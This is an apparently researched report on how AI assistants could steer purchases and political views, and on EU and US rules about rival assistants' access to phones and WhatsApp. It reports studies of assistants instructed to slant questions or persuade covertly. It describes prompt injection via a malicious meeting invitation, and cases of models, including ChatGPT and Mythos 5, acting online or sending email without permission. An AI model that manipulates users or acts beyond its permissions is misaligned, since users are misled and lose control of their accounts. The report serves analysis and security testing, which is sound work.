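A provider could influence a choice through the questions its assistant asks, without altering the recommendation itself. Suppose one pair of headphones sounds better, another is more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. An assistant designed to sell the comfortable pair asks, "Which matters more to you, comfort or battery life?" The customer truthfully says comfort and gets the comfortable pair. But she cares most about sound, which the assistant never asked about.

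In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) tested whether an assistant's question can steer which product a simulated customer gets. GPT-6 Sol asked the question, and a separate recommender that knew nothing about the sponsor chose the product. After neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. Telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from one product did not change that share. When Li told it to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70%. Twelve customers got a worse product than they would have after a neutral question, and none got a better one.

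The mild instruction had no effect in Li's test, although a soft suggestion did in the flight experiment. The model making the recommendation knew about the sponsor in the flight experiment but not in Li's test. Keeping that information from the recommender may therefore protect users, unless the provider deliberately writes misleading questions. But Li's test used only pairs of products with invented scores, and no human shoppers took part.

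Users can defend themselves to some extent by asking for a neutral comparison table. PulseAugur reports on a paper in which this short request cut sponsored recommendations from nearly 50% to as low as zero. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old. The request helps only people who think to make it, and it can't help someone who has told an agent to buy a product without consulting them first.

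### How providers earn money from recommendations

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to include advertisements in its answers lowered its scores on some standard tests by only about 2%. Users are therefore unlikely to be able to tell from the quality of an assistant's answers that it has been instructed to advertise.

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheaper Go plan, but not on its more expensive plans. Advertisers at first paid $60 per thousand times an advertisement was shown, according to the Autorité de la concurrence, but by April the price had fallen to $25. They could also pay $3 to $5 per click. At those prices, OpenAI earns 2.5 cents for showing an advertisement and at least 120 times as much for a click. It therefore has a reason to care whether ChatGPT's answers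 make people want to click the advertisements below them.

OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, because a separate system selects and displays the ads. Another provider told the French authority that advertising could not technically affect its assistant's responses. The authority reported these assurances without testing them, and noted that it had received no similar assurances about other commercial partnerships. A hotel chain that paid to connect its booking system to an assistant would not count as an advertiser, but the payment might still affect which hotels the assistant suggests.

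The separation between advertising and the assistant's advice could also become harder to see. Companies are testing "conversational ads", which let users click on an ad and chat with the advertiser. Some people may mistake what the advertiser tells them for the assistant's advice. In the e-book experiment, sponsored books sold far better when a chatbot argued for them than when they merely appeared first, which suggests why advertisers would want this format.

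Other companies have avoided or dropped advertising in their assistants. Google had no advertisements in Gemini as of July 2026 and relied on subscriptions, and Meta AI showed none in the EU. Perplexity tried them but stopped in early 2026 because it feared losing users' trust, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertisements. These policies are evidence that trust has commercial value, but the companies can change them, and Google and Meta already make most of their money from advertising elsewhere.

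Commissions give a provider a more direct interest in the sale. OpenAI charged shops a fee on purchases through Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT payment service it has since dropped. At the launch in September 2025, it said the fee didn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT took into account whether a shop offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI justified this by saying it made buying easier for users, which is probably true. It also brought in fees, so it is hard to tell whether the rule was written for users or for OpenAI.

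Automatic reordering would make each choice an assistant influences more valuable to the sponsor. If an assistant picks a sponsored detergent once and reorders it every month, the sponsor gets twelve sales a year. The French authority warns that such an agent may not check whether a cheaper or better product has appeared since.

### Could an outsider tell?

The experiments show that a provider could steer many people's choices, at least when the stakes are low, and that most of them wouldn't notice. They don't show that any provider does this, because in the studies of sponsored flights, books and headphones, the researchers wrote the commercial instructions themselves. The French authority examined real assistants but not the effect of payments. Sally Hubbard of the Open Markets Institute asks how someone buying an airline ticket can know that the agent isn't overcharging them and taking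 a cut, but no one has documented a case of this.

The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because this kind of steering would be hard to detect. Users rarely notice it, so few would complain. Reading the answers may not reveal it either. Li had another model judge 20 of the recommendations that followed a slanted question, and it rated all 20 as consistent with what the customer had said, even though five of the customers had got a clearly worse product. The judge did flag the one-sided questions when it assessed those separately, so an auditor should look at the whole conversation. But Li could identify the five worse outcomes only because the experiment had fixed the customers' preferences in advance. With real customers, an auditor would need to see the provider's hidden instructions or send the same requests before and after a business started paying.

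## Could the owner of an assistant gain political power from it?

A provider that can steer people towards a hotel could also try to steer them towards a political party. It could choose which facts they see, argue with them directly, or refuse to serve people who depend on it. Researchers have studied persuasion most closely, and its effect looks small in ordinary use. They have less evidence on slanted information, and almost none on assistants that refuse service for political ends.

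### Choosing the facts

Suppose a voter asks an assistant what is in the new budget. It reads a dozen articles and writes a four-sentence summary that mentions the rise in fuel tax but not the rise in pensions. Every sentence is true, but the voter never sees a headline about pensions that might make her realize something was left out.

The power this gives an owner depends on how many people get their news from chatbots. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), but only 1% of people call them their main source. Use is highest among the young, at 17%, and among people who follow the news closely. Press Gazette notes that use isn't rising in the UK or the US. An owner who left out a story would therefore mostly be hiding it from people who are likely to come across it elsewhere.

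A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a source is. This could give a chatbot's owner some influence over which newspapers people believe.

AI assistants' answers about news and elections contain many errors, though estimates vary with the test. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers. Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) described a study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one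 factual error.

Other tests from 2026 are more encouraging. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate and none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive topics, but some were out of date or presented one UK nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to write 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than search engines.

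An owner gains political power from an assistant's mistakes or omissions only if they favour the same side and change what people think. These error rates therefore don't measure political power. For example, a chatbot that gives everyone last year's benefit rate is wrong without helping any party. Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, in *Reckoning with AI Agents*, call the evidence on the second condition "limited and mixed".

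### What happened when xAI changed Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest evidence that one company can change every user's answers at once. Grok follows background instructions called a *system prompt*. Anyone who can edit that text can, within minutes, change the answers that millions of people get.

On May 14, 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that this continued for several hours until users drew attention to it. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by someone who had bypassed its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok 24 hours a day. xAI had given a similar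 explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

In July, Grok received official new instructions to assume that some media information was biased, and users soon complained that its answers had moved to the right, according to Fortune (2025). Grok also gave antisemitic answers that month. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that the changes followed answers that had frustrated Musk, including its claim that right-wing political violence had been deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016.

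The New York Times measured the shift by putting 41 political questions to Grok under successive system prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). So xAI could change Grok's answers for every user but had much less control over the political direction in which they moved.

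An owner's views can also influence answers without anyone planning it. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic to align its answer with their views. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation and notes that the company added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis.

These cases are only weak evidence that outsiders would catch a more careful owner. People noticed the May change quickly because South African politics was obviously out of place in a chat about baseball. The Times could compare system prompts because it had the old ones. A company that trained a mild slant into the model itself would leave no such text to compare. Outsiders could still ask the same political questions every week and look for sudden shifts, but they would find it harder to recognize a slant that had been there from the start.

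### Arguing with users

Chatbots can substantially change people's political opinions when people agree to discuss politics with them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments, which covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and one version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In a follow-up with an earlier version, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Training a model to persuade could add more to the effect than tailoring its arguments to each person, which added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

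*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, in which AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, so it seems to come from the number of claims the AI makes. Most of the persuasive effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

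Votes are harder to move than opinions on policy. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters almost four points towards Trump, while the pro-Harris one moved Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the effect lasted a month.

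The participants in the voting experiment knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. An owner who wanted to influence an election would have to do it during everyday use, while people were asking about things like recipes and spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. Another group used an unmodified assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

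Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no vote about paying everyone $1,500 a month, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 1 percentage point from the hidden persuasion, which could be due to chance, and 21 points from the open conversation.

Hidden persuasion did so little partly because the assistant had few chances to try it. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested questions to everyone's home screen. Passing mentions also seem to have little effect. People whose earlier conversations gave the assistant more chances to bring up the topic heard the arguments more than twice as often as those whose conversations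 gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

A user who asks for a book gives the assistant a chance to promote one, but users seldom give it a similar chance to influence their vote. An Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues found that in one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

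A determined company might persuade more people than the experiment did. Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions and did not train a model to persuade, and their participants knew they were in a study. But they chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it, so the effect may be smaller on other issues. As a rough illustration of a 1-point effect, suppose 30% of voters in a referendum used the same assistant and it persuaded one in a hundred of them to switch sides. That would move 0.3% of all votes and change the gap between the two sides by 0.6 points. This could decide a very close vote, but the company would have to keep the scheme secret for weeks.

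### Refusing service

An owner could also pressure people by cutting them off. Colville warns that companies controlling agents may come to control access to essential services and use that power for political coercion. If most people in a country paid bills, renewed prescriptions and claimed benefits through one assistant, its owner could suspend the accounts of people organizing a boycott. It could also threaten to leave the country if parliament passed a law it disliked, and the threat alone might be enough to stop the law.

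No assistant's owner is known to have gained political power from it, but a social media company has done something similar. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia while parliament was debating a law that would make platforms pay publishers. The block also took down pages belonging to health and emergency services. The government agreed to amend the law, and Facebook restored the news within days. Facebook's owner, Meta, blocked news in Canada in August 2023 over a similar law, which took effect that December anyway.

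The argument applies to assistants only if people can't manage without a particular one, and today they can. Agents still handle very few errands, and a person who loses access to ChatGPT can open Gemini or the bank's own app. The threat would become serious if businesses and public offices dealt with people only through assistants, or if every large provider refused the same person.

A milder kind of refusal is already possible. In their study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for. If two rival campaigns paid for the same assistant, one might get forceful letters to voters while the other got cautious summaries. The supplier would have given one side an advantage even though both had equal access. Outsiders could test for this fairly easily by requesting the same letter for each side.

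### Pressure from governments

A government that wanted to influence hundreds of newspapers would have to pressure hundreds of editors. Three companies have most of the users of AI assistants, so a government would need to pressure far fewer people to influence them.

In September 2021, as voting began in Russia's parliamentary elections, Apple and Google removed an app made by opposition leader Alexei Navalny's movement that told people which candidates to support. The Russian authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' staff in the country. Because the companies controlled the two main app stores, the government could stop the app by pressuring them, even though neither wanted to help it win.

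China directly regulates assistants' answers through 2023 rules that require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In August 2026, NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims promoted by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study* (2026). The rules are one plausible cause, but the models may also have learned the claims from Chinese websites.

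Democratic governments can influence AI companies as customers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't apply to the versions ordinary people use, but a company may not want to maintain separate models for the government and the public. Whoever judges neutrality for the government could therefore also influence the models the public uses.

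A state can also influence an assistant's answers without the provider's cooperation, by publishing material for the assistant to find. NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot cited a fake news site, reportedly controlled by the Chinese government, to support a false claim about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. This method is easier than pressuring a company but less reliable, because the provider has good reason to block such sites.

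### Distrust, competition and older media

Distrust of chatbots should limit their influence, but chatbot users are more trusting than the general public. The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of people trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 44% of chatbot users. In the 27 countries where it asked about links, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, which is a little under half of the users, if they remember correctly. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

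Suspicion helps people resist open persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot changes fewer minds when people think it is politically biased. But people are poor at judging when to be suspicious. In the experiments with debaters, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Checking a link also confirms only what the answer includes, so the voter who asked about the budget still wouldn't learn about pensions.

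Competition gives owners a reason not to slant their assistant's answers, because users can switch to a rival. The participants whose assistant secretly argued with them rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although the differences were small. But people won't leave over a slant they haven't noticed, and switching doesn't help if a government rule binds every provider. Competition might also produce a left-wing assistant and a right-wing one, which would divide the power between owners without making anyone's answers more balanced.

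Press owners had comparable power long before AI. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz (2009) studied British newspapers that switched their support to Labour before the 1997 election, and estimated that the papers persuaded between 10% and 25% of their readers to vote for the party. The estimates come from reader surveys rather than a randomized experiment, but they are far larger than the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot. Newspapers covered politics every day, and their readers bought them partly for that coverage.

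Societies have lived with powerful media owners, but some of the protections against them don't apply to assistants. Everyone could read the same front page, including rival editors and the politicians it attacked. An assistant answers each person privately, and two people who ask the same question may get different answers. A newspaper owner also needed editors and reporters to cooperate with a change in editorial position, and some of them would resign or tell others about it. At xAI, one person with access to the system prompt could change the assistant's answers alone.

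## Can the owner of a phone or messaging service shut out rival assistants?

A person who notices her assistant favouring certain hotels, or one side in an election, can switch to a rival, but only if the rival can do the same tasks on her phone. Apple and Google write the operating systems of nearly all smartphones. Both have their own assistants and decide what other companies' assistants may do on those phones. Meta has a similar position in WhatsApp.

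### What an assistant needs from a phone

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper by the economist Fiona Scott Morton (2026) for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, lists four things an assistant needs on a phone, all of which the operating system controls. The user must be able to call up the assistant (invocation), and the assistant must be able to find out what she is doing (context), carry out tasks in her apps (actions) and use the phone's processor and memory (resources).

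Suppose someone with flour on her hands says, "Tell Sam I'll bring the dessert he asked about." The phone's main processor is asleep, but a small low-power chip is listening for a wake word. On Android, Google has closed that chip to assistants that users install themselves, although a phone maker can arrange an exception for a partner, as Samsung did for Perplexity. With most other assistants, she would have to wash her hands, unlock the phone and open an app.

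The assistant then has to find out which dessert Sam meant. Android keeps data from the phone's apps in a central store called AppSearch, but only the default assistant can read it, and there can be only one default. To send the message, Gemini can use App Functions, which lets apps offer tasks such as "send a message", or Computer Control, which opens an app in a separate virtual window and taps through it. A rival without these tools can only write a message for her to copy and paste. The rival also needs permission to keep working in the background, or it may stop when the screen goes dark.

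A gap in any one of these four steps can make the whole errand fail. An assistant that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes about 81% of errands. If its success rate at one step falls to 10%, it completes fewer than 9%. A better model can't make up for this, because even perfect performance on the other three steps would only raise the total to 10%.

Chatbots have done well without this access. Google security executives Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) say in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. These apps run in sandboxes, which keep each app away from the others' data. That doesn't stop a chatbot from answering questions, but an agent that carries out tasks for the user needs access outside its sandbox.

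Scott Morton fears that Google will repeat what it did in search, where it paid tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default on phones and browsers. Rivals then got too few searches to improve their products. This is a forecast, since she accepts that competition between AI services is strong today, but she wants regulators to act before it happens.

### The European decision on Android

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the operating-system features that its own services use. The European Commission doesn't have to prove that withholding a feature harmed anyone. Ordinary competition law is much slower. The Commission fined Google in 2018 over the terms on which phone makers had to pre-install its apps, and Google's last appeal failed only on July 2, 2026, when the Court of Justice of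 the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion in *Google Android* (2026).

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must apply Article 6(7) to AI services on Android. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that the decision is binding but carries no fine. To punish Google for ignoring it, the Commission would have to open a separate case. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes the 11 features that Google must open.

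| Group | Feature | What an assistant can do with it | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open on top of the current app and see what is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone | Yes |
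| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unasked, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as "create a note" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app by imitating the user | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as Bluetooth or brightness | Yes |
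| Resources | Android's on-device models | Use models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | Its own on-device models | Install and run them on the same terms as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Rivals' access must be as effective as Google's own. If one press of a button opens Gemini, Google can't make people go through five menus to set up ChatGPT the same way. It also can't reserve a feature for the default assistant, so a user could give two assistants access to the same data. When Google adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must offer that function to rivals at the same time. These requirements also cover Android phones from other manufacturers, and Google can't pass the work of meeting them on to those manufacturers.

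Google must publish draft terms for certification by February 1, 2027, and final terms by May 1, when it must also start accepting applications. It must answer each applicant within four weeks. The features are due in Android 18, by August 1, 2027 at the latest. Google has until August 1, 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Until then, someone who wants one assistant for cooking and another for work may be able to activate only one of them by voice.

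The decision could affect roughly 256 million Android phones. BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that EU rules cover 427 million iPhones and Android phones. The 256 million figure assumes that about 60% of them run Android, in line with the Commission's figure for users.

But the decision binds only Google. It requires Google to open eight of its apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps, to structured integration, while other developers still choose which tasks and stored data to offer assistants. Phone makers may continue to choose a default assistant and charge for that position. A European could therefore buy a new phone in late 2027 that lets every assistant work properly but still has Gemini as the default.

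### Google's appeal

On September 28, 2026, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the action as Case T-639/26. Google has publicly given two main reasons for the challenge. It says that Android is already open, and its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, says the decision would "weaken vital security protections" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*).

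Bethell's widely reported warning of "irreversible harm" was about a separate decision, issued the same day, that requires Google to share search data with competitors. The complaint about poorly anonymized searches is therefore irrelevant to whether Claude may use a wake word. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has challenged both decisions.

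Appealing doesn't suspend an EU decision. Unless the court grants a suspension, Google must keep to the timetable while the case continues.

### How dangerous is the access?

An assistant with access to someone's messages and apps can do damage if it is badly made, and more if a criminal controls it. An attacker could also use prompt injection, which worked on some of the shopping agents in the simulated market, to make an honest company's assistant harm its user, for example by forwarding private emails.

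Kleidermacher and Liderman object most strongly to the rules on ambient data. These rules bar Google from requiring certification before an app gets live access to the microphone, camera and screen, and they warn that malware authors want this kind of hidden, continuous access. The Commission answers that rivals will face the same conditions on consent and user awareness as Google, so the access needn't be hidden. Privacy and cybersecurity law still applies, and Article 6(7) lets Google take measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the integrity of its system.

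Equal conditions are fair to competitors but don't necessarily protect users, because the same microphone access is riskier when the developer has poor security. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) points out that a user may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation and still be unable to judge whether it can keep the recording safe. This risk is Google's strongest objection. The Commission rejected Google's request to restrict these features but left it free to ask again.

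Google also objects to letting users give an uncertified service access to the five restricted features, which include screen automation. A fraudster could talk a frightened user through the steps over the phone. But without this option, a certifier's refusal would be final, and people who build an assistant for their own phone might be unable to use it fully. A waiting period before the access takes effect might stop many scams and would barely inconvenience people who build their own assistants.

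Google's figures on fraud are little help in estimating the size of these risks. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite $442 billion in annual scam losses, which they call roughly 1% of the world's economic output, though it is closer to 0.4%. Most of this fraud already happens without AI assistants that have deep access to phones, so the total doesn't measure how much fraud the decision would add. Several of the twelve security specialists who signed the post work for testing or certification companies that could gain business from stricter checks.

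Apple, which would face similar demands if the Commission turned to the iPhone, objected to the draft measures in May. Apple (2026) argued that the draft relied almost entirely on consent screens, and that people can't keep track of permissions for several apps that watch and act all the time. The final decision partly meets this objection by adding certification and letting Google suspend a certified assistant when there is consistent evidence of serious harm, but neither safeguard covers ambient data.

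Apple's alternative is a trusted agent inside the operating system. A rival assistant would go through this agent to find Sam's message or send a reply, without direct access to the inbox. This would limit the damage from a hijacked assistant. But the rival would get only the information the owner's agent passed on, and could do only what that agent allowed. If the agent missed Sam's message, the user would probably blame the rival.

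Google argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants can safely get access to Android's functions because phone makers help to vet them. Perplexity got its wake word on Samsung phones through this sort of partnership. But a partnership is also a business deal, and a small company with a secure assistant may have nothing that Samsung wants.

Experts interviewed for the BNN Bloomberg article agreed that outside access could be dangerous, though some doubted that privacy was Google's main reason for resisting it. Colville likewise argues that established companies profit from making openness look dangerous. Bologa's response is sensible. A company's commercial interest is a reason to test its security claims, but it doesn't prove them false. Regulators should also examine the safeguards on the company's own assistant.

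### Who decides which assistants are safe

The five features Google may restrict are among those a rival most needs, because they let an assistant search the user's data and act in her apps. In Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the competition-law scholar Alba Ribera Martínez argues that certification gives Google back some of the discretion the DMA was supposed to remove. Google writes the detailed terms, approves the independent certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals.

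She also finds the criteria too vague. For example, an assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and two honest examiners could disagree about whether it is. If Google rejected a competitor on this ground, the Commission would find it hard to show that the rejection was unfair.

The Commission was stricter with Apple in 2025, when it said that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit from Article 6(7). Ribera Martínez thinks the most likely explanation for the difference is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. That seems a good reason to treat them differently, since a security flaw in an assistant could lead to an emptied bank account, whereas one in a pair of headphones might leak a conversation.

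Other changes since the April draft make Google's compliance harder to check. For certain functions, such as adding a rival's wake word, the draft required a documented API, which outsiders could test against what Google promised. The final text requires only that rivals have "the ability" to do these things. The draft also required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final text requires a public version only of the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Ribera Martínez worries that the Commission will have to find problems itself instead of relying on complaints from competitors who have seen the reports.

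Google has the opposite complaint. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that independent certifiers could approve an assistant "without any oversight by Google", and they want Google to keep the final say over approval, suspension and revocation. This overstates the problem, since Google chooses the certifiers and can suspend assistants they have approved, though it can't insist on deciding every application itself. The decision also bars Google from adding commercial conditions and, according to Bologa, requires Google's own services to meet the same criteria. An overly strict rule would therefore hurt Gemini too.

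Bologa proposes to test assistants before they get access. For example, an assistant asked to rearrange a meeting would receive an invitation containing malicious instructions. Examiners would also check what happens when something tries to send the user's data to an unapproved service, and when the user withdraws permission to read her calendar. Certifiers and the Commission would see which safeguards worked, and Google's assistant would take the same tests.

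Some evidence suggests that such tests are needed. Bologa cites a researcher who reported in *Nature* that ChatGPT, told only to "continue", sent emails from their account without explicit permission. Bologa also describes a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI models took 19 actions online without permission, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute found no resulting harm in the real world. It had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary phone assistant would misbehave.

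Tests like these would make the vague criteria much easier to apply, because an examiner can see whether an assistant obeyed the malicious invitation. But passing a test once proves little, since a model may respond differently each time. If an assistant obeyed such an invitation once in 200 attempts, 20 trials would miss the flaw about 90% of the time, and examiners would need about 600 for a 95% chance of catching it. Software can run 600 trials quickly, but examiners would have to repeat them when the model changed, and vary them so that developers couldn't train their assistants to pass specific tests.

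### Siri and the iPhone

Apple allows outside assistants on the iPhone but keeps Siri as the main one. Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass a question to ChatGPT, if the user agrees, and show the answer. Users can also open the ChatGPT app or, on newer iPhones, assign it to a button on the side. ChatGPT can't use Siri's wake word, and iOS doesn't let one app operate another by tapping through its screens.

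Siri's connection to ChatGPT led to a US lawsuit, *X Corp. v. Apple*, filed in August 2025. Elon Musk's companies allege that Apple gave OpenAI an exclusive position and shut out competitors such as Grok. In January 2026 Apple and Google also announced a partnership in which Google's Gemini models would underlie Apple's next generation of AI. Scott Morton wants this partnership investigated separately, because the companies that control the two main phone systems would be relying on the same models.

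Article 6(7) also applies to Apple, but the Commission has not specified what Apple must do for rival assistants. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission's earlier decisions on Apple were the first of their kind, and the main one covered nine iPhone features for connected devices, such as showing notifications on other companies' smartwatches. Apple notes that the Android measures have no legal effect on it and says that applying them to the iPhone would dismantle its security model.

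In June 2026 Apple announced that it would not launch its new Siri on iPhones and iPads in the EU for the time being, and blamed the DMA. Holding Siri back may reduce what Apple has to share with rivals, since Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to share the features that its own services use. The rule is meant to give people a choice of assistants, but so far it has left European iPhone owners without one that people elsewhere can use. Scott Morton expects Apple to give in fairly soon, because Europe is too large a market to leave without Apple's best assistant. If Apple can hold out for years, the rule will look much more harmful.

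### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has more than three billion users, and for a while some of them could message ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot like any other contact. The companies connected their chatbots through WhatsApp's API for businesses. In October 2025, Meta changed the API's terms to exclude companies whose main product on it was a general-purpose AI assistant. An airline could still use a chatbot to answer questions about lost luggage, but OpenAI and Microsoft had to withdraw ChatGPT and Copilot by January 15, 2026. Meta AI remained available through its own button in the app.

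Meta said it had designed the API for businesses to serve their customers, and that the chatbots were straining its systems. It also argued that people could get the chatbots from app stores and websites. They can, which makes exclusion from WhatsApp less serious than exclusion from a phone's basic functions. But OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, and many of them might not bother to install another app when Meta AI was already in WhatsApp.

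Italy's competition authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for adding Meta AI to WhatsApp without users' consent. It extended the case to the new terms and, in December, ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy until the case was decided. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area that month. In February 2026, the Commission told Meta that it also intended to order temporary access, because rivals might suffer lasting damage before an ordinary investigation ended. Both authorities relied on the general ban on abusing a dominant position rather than the DMA.

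In March 2026, with the Commission's case still open, Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for twelve months, for a fee of roughly 5 to 13 cents per message, depending on the country. A user who got 20 replies a day would cost the chatbot's provider at least €30 a month, more than a standard ChatGPT subscription. Few companies could pay that for users of a free assistant. Meta doesn't have to charge itself for Meta AI's replies, so the fee could keep rivals out almost as well as the ban did. A fee that covered only the cost of carrying the messages would be easier to defend, since OpenAI has no obvious claim to free use of Meta's servers.

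### Default contracts in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 6(7), but a court has limited how Google can pay for Gemini's place on phones. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. In his remedies ruling on September 2, 2025, he barred Google from exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, partly to stop it from extending its dominance in search to AI. He refused to make Google sell Chrome.

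Under the ruling, Google can't withhold its app store from a phone maker that won't install Gemini. It also can't forbid a phone maker to install a rival assistant such as Perplexity alongside Gemini, or pay it to leave the rival out. It can still pay to have Gemini installed or made the default, but for no more than a year at a time. Google had been making such payments to Samsung since January 2025, according to testimony in the case.

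Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states in the case cross-appealed in February. Google asked to postpone the parts of the ruling that require it to share data with competitors, but not the limits on its contracts.

Annual contracts let rivals bid for the default position every year, but that helps only those who can afford to outbid Google. The search-engine experiment with Bing showed that defaults have a large effect on users who aren't paying attention. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes that phone makers could still choose a default, but users should have a simple setting to assign the button or wake word to another assistant.

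With such a setting, an American could press the button and get Claude, but Mehta's ruling doesn't require Google to let Claude search the data in her apps or send the message to Sam.

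## Can a website refuse a user's assistant?

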